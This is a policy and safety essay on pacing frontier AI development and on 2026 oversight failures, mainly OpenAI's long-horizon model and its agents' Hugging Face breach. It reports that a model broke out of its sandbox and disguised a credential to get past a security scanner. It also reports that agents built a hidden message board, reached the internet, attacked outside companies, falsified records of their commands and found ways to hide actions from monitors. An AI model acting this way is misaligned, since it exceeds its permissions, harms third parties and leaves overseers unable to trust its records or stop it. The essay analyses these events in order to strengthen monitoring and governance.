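Checkpoints take time, and a company that skips them may get ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement among developers that progress may have to slow, along with a belief that no laboratory can afford to brake alone. A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. With invented values for one laboratory:

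| | Rival waits | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory waits | 3 | 1 |
| Laboratory presses on | 4 | 2 |

Each company gets one point more by pressing on, whatever the other does, so both press on and get 2, although they could have had 3 if both had waited. A promise to wait doesn't help unless each can tell whether the other is keeping it. If each could see the other's breach and respond in kind, a company that cheated would get 4 for a short time and then 2, and waiting would become the better choice for a company that expected to be around for long.

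On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the number soon passed 1,200. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026), the signatories saw a real risk that development would outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that they asked for help preparing a way to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

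Six weeks later, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His reasons were that AI's growing role in AI development had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computers. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. But he considered current models excellent to study, and thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

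His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access so they could check its training processes as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The first step matters most for the prisoner's dilemma because it lets rivals learn whether the others are keeping their promises. Anthropic committed to it alone, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

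The two governments that matter most were unenthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Trump's objection is the rivals argument applied to countries. Amodei accepts part of it, since he opposes a complete stop and wants to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States and its allies can slow down without losing their lead. This position makes his plan easier to defend in Washington but gives Beijing a reason to distrust it.

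Even a willing company may find it hard to slow down. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Stopping work on one model therefore doesn't necessarily slow a company's research much, and a rule about pace would have to cover how the freed computing power may be used.

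The objection that rivals will pull ahead is strong against a long halt by a single company, but much weaker against checkpoints that take a few days or weeks, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. A company can also benefit from these checkpoints if they catch a fault that would have ruined a training run, though nobody should expect the benefits to outweigh the delay every time.

### Whose control it would be

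Every checkpoint described so far could exist inside a company, with a few dozen people making all the decisions. Humans would literally be in control, but most of the people affected would have no say. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. An industry leader that asks everyone to slow down may benefit from the slowdown even if the request is sincere.

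The developers say they agree that the public should decide. OpenAI writes that whether and how to proceed must depend partly on informed democratic choices. Amodei's second essay calls for binding law. According to Diario TI, his reason is that a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger everyone. Under his proposals, public authorities could block training and internal use, states could set stricter rules than the federal minimum, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they had complied with the rules.

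Some politicians want the public to be able to decide, through elected representatives, that superintelligent AI should not be developed at all. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw it permanently. Amodei's framework, by contrast, assumes that development will continue and gives regulators power over how and when.

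A law would still leave the public dependent on what insiders disclose. Anthropic kept parts of METR's findings from publication because they were commercially sensitive and might show others how to speed up AI development. Both reasons are plausible, but voters and most legislators had to rely on METR's judgement of material they couldn't see. Relying on evaluators would be easier to accept if a public body chose them and they answered to it, rather than being invited by the company.

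Faster AI development also makes public control harder. The Next Web reports Anthropic's observation that even a self-improving AI couldn't make elections come sooner than a constitution allows. If companies develop models twice as fast, voters have half as many elections in which to respond to each generation.

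## How monitoring and human control worked in practice in 2026

Laws and evaluators can address only problems that someone has noticed, and usually only the developer can notice them. OpenAI had several chances to notice such problems in 2026. It handled one fairly well, missed another for almost two months, and then changed its rules about what monitors its agents and who has to stop them.

### The long-horizon model

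In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The model could work by itself for very long periods, and the company allowed only limited, monitored internal use. OpenAI still saw misbehaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

In one experiment, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. But the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated computer meant to block its access to outside sites, and posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. Publishing a training trick probably did little harm, but OpenAI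 could not undo it.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model when it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then disguised the credential it was using, and wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to remember its instructions on long tasks, and added the monitor that reviews whole trajectories. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. By 20 July, several weeks after the model's return, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards.

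Human control worked roughly as intended in this case. Few people had access to the model, someone noticed the problem, and OpenAI withdrew the model until it had better safeguards. However, the replay was an easy test because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around the same incidents. OpenAI also didn't report a catch rate. In one of the misses it called low-severity, the model, without a good reason, logged in to other running machines and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. A different group of OpenAI's agents was doing a more serious version of this in the same month.

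### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published its account of the long-horizon model on 20 July. The same day, its investigators established that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion four days earlier without knowing who was responsible.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant them to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to use an internal service for installing software to post messages to each other and reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. The date when Hugging Face's exposure ended comes from METR's investigation.

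| Date | What the agents did | Who or what noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet during training | An internal team | Leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the software service | A security tool raised an alert | The evaluation continued |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | The outage was obvious | The security team closed one route and rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed |
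| 8 July | Rebuilt the message board and regained internet access | No alert in OpenAI's timeline | None |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An OpenAI security alert | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and traced the breach to its agents |

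The agents first reached the internet on 26 May, 54 days before the alert that finally led OpenAI to stop them. Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems six days before OpenAI acted.

People inside OpenAI had noticed earlier signs, but no one stopped the work in response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the June alert came from a cybersecurity monitoring tool. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* links the alert to agents using an improvised message board. A July repair cleared the board as a side effect, but it addressed a service outage rather than the agents' evasion of their restrictions. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

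OpenAI wasn't running chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations, so they couldn't have helped. It had used them on many of its large reinforcement learning runs and on most internal use of coding agents, which it considered riskier. The breach suggests that a developer can misjudge where monitoring matters, but it is poor evidence that reading a model's reasoning doesn't work.

OpenAI says the monitoring system it was running by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That may well be right, since the agents discussed what they were doing openly. But the company had used what it learned from the incident to make a monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the August system includes those improvements, it had an easier task than any monitor would have had in July. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, which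 hadn't happened in June.

### What the reasoning explained afterwards

In late July and August, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

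The agents' reasoning indicated that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked, though from their actions alone the breach might have looked like a theft of test answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI hadn't included that check in its version of the test, so the agents kept going for days without any prospect of a better score.

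Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible.

The transcripts also show one agent writing, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and pausing. When another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, the first treated it as authorisation and continued. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board soon joined the attack, although their reasoning showed that they knew it was outside their task. A few refused and wrote that the others' conduct was unethical. A monitor could have learned about the attack from these refusals as well as from the attackers' reasoning.

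The agents had found a way to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained records falsified in this way. METR found only small, obvious tests of this, but it could have missed subtler cases. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that they may have learned to reason without regard to whether scorers would read their chains of thought, since OpenAI tries not to train on them. If so, the norm against grading reasoning had the unexpected benefit of keeping the reasoning useful as evidence when the record of actions was unreliable.

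Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would take 100 hours to read a transcript of 2 million tokens, or very roughly 1.5 million words, and about 65 working years to read 1,300 of that length. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, using about $400,000 of computing credits.

These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent, asked to review the case, suggested the concern might be exaggerated because other agents on the message board had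 approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators on purpose.

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, said the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) takes this as a sign that chain-of-thought monitoring may not be a very effective defence. The concern is reasonable, but METR needed a correct account of what hundreds of agents did over several days and why, while a monitor only has to detect enough suspicious behaviour to interrupt one agent. The tendency to accept an agent's own justification is more worrying, because a monitor with the same tendency could be given a plain description of an attack and still treat it as authorized.

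### Alerts with a deadline

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a larger monitoring system. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI extended it to all of Astra's tool use inside the company after deciding on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. These rules would have covered the July evaluations.

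Activation probes and automated investigators do the screening. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, an unresolved alert should stop an evaluation, whereas in June the evaluation kept running after an ambiguous alert. Each false alarm would cause a pause, so the rule will be hard to keep if the automated investigators let through anything like the 9,999 false alarms in the earlier example. Monitoring already uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, which gives a company another reason to cut back on it.

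The two half-hour limits add up to an hour. That would have been quick enough in July, when the agents took about three days to get from the new message board to Hugging Face, but it might be too slow for a simpler attack. One agent on the board gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal before going ahead. OpenAI wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person. In such a system, people could still keep the more important power of deciding whether the work restarts.

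Outside researchers found gaps in the system as it stood before this expansion. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they also estimated the system could cover only 75% to 94% of what agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models did inside the company. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't checked the fixes.

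### Pauses in training

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause had ended by the time the company announced it on 18 August, but its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

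The next pause came less than a month later, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. The company announced that training had resumed about three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

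OpenAI used the pause to have teams of its own agents try to break out. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no internet route agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That is useful evidence, but it leaves open whether an agent could use a difficult route without the monitors noticing, and the agents in July had spent days on difficult routes.

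The wider review of past activity found incidents beyond the Hugging Face breach. By late October, OpenAI had told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Records again helped the company explain what had happened, but the warning still came after the activity.

In one case, a developer acted before any public harm occurred. At the end of September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI's next release was GPT-6.2 Astra, so it seems to have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra rather than delayed it.

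Anthropic made a similar choice about training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites METR as saying that Anthropic has also reported agents escaping their sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

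These decisions show that companies can halt valuable work, even at considerable expense. In each case, though, the company's own managers decided when to stop, what to fix and when they had fixed enough. The researchers who investigated the July breach had no say in these decisions, and their agreed scope did not cover assessing OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs.

### What a safety case for training has to show

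A company that restarts training after a pause implies that the work is now safe enough. It can make that claim explicit in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies safety cases to development, including training, so a developer would have to justify a model before finishing it.

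OpenAI took up this approach in September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its rule against showing a model's reasoning to automated graders also protects evidence that a safety case would need.

The company's August announcement relied on three kinds of safeguard: alignment, security and monitoring. A case for a training run or evaluation would need to support a claim about each. The July evaluations would have failed on all three:

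| Claim | What would show it to be wrong | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: agents will rarely try to leave their task | Agents try to leave it in realistic tests | About 700 joined an attack outside their task |
| Security: an agent that tries will not get out | A model or a human tester gets out | Agents reached the internet and outside companies |
| Monitoring: if an agent gets out, people will know in time to stop it | An escape raises no alert, or nobody acts on the alert | Reasoning monitors weren't running, and earlier warnings didn't stop the work |

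A model's behavior can depend heavily on the instructions and software around it. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with those used in ChatGPT. A safety case based on how the model behaved for customers would therefore have been very weak evidence of how it would behave in the evaluation in which it attacked Hugging Face.

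Monitoring is the last of the three safeguards to act. It works only if the monitor covers the run, recognises the misbehaviour and alerts someone who then stops it. METR and Redwood estimated that OpenAI's monitoring covered between 75% and 94% of runs. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor recognises 90% of the bad runs it covers, and staff stop 90% of those in time. The company would then stop 61% of bad runs with 75% coverage, and 76% (0.94 × 0.9 × 0.9) with 94% coverage. A developer that reported only how often its monitor recognises misbehaviour would leave out how many runs it covers and how often staff act in time.

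Three safeguards are less reassuring if one failure can cause another. If each failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But an agent that breaks out of the sandbox might also hide from the monitor. If it could do so half the time, all three would fail together one time in 200. The outside researchers found a way for agents to hide their actions, so a safety case would need evidence that the monitor keeps working after the sandbox has failed.

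A good case would also state in advance which findings would make the company stop. For monitoring, these might include a planted attack that the monitor missed, a drop in coverage, or a serious alert that nobody resolved within the 30 minutes. The company should also reopen the case when it changes models. Astra's reasoning revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a monitor's results on Sol were weak evidence of how well the monitor would work on Astra.

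### Access and authority outside the companies

Someone also has to judge whether the case is sound. The developer knows the most about the system, but it would be delayed if the case were rejected.

Outsiders could read raw reasoning in 2026 only by invitation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI twice invited the researchers back and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps in the first. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine, limited how many passages of reasoning they could quote, and could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could state whether the redactions removed anything important to its conclusions.

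The review of OpenAI's monitoring system gave its two researchers deeper access but made less information public. They could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a full list of ways to evade the monitor would help people evade it, as well as future models trained on the text. But the public has to trust both the evaluators and OpenAI's statement that it has fixed the flaws.

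Evaluators who depend on companies' invitations also have a reason to soften their criticism. METR says it worried about discouraging companies from allowing future investigations, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. If the law required companies to allow this, evaluators would have much less reason to hold back.

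On 29 September, President Trump signed a voluntary White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord carries no penalty. An auditor could be very useful if a company chose to show it raw transcripts, but it would have no legal power to demand them or to stop a training run.

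Companies can also weaken their own promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change is understandable given the pressure from rivals, but it removes the commitment when a company would be most tempted to continue. Even the old pledge gave no one outside Anthropic the power to enforce it.

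US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it.

Such an order would depend on the Secretary learning about the problem in time. Developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a model hiding its actions from monitoring, and only when these happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a structured test, so a developer could argue that it had no duty to report the incident the bill's sponsors cite.
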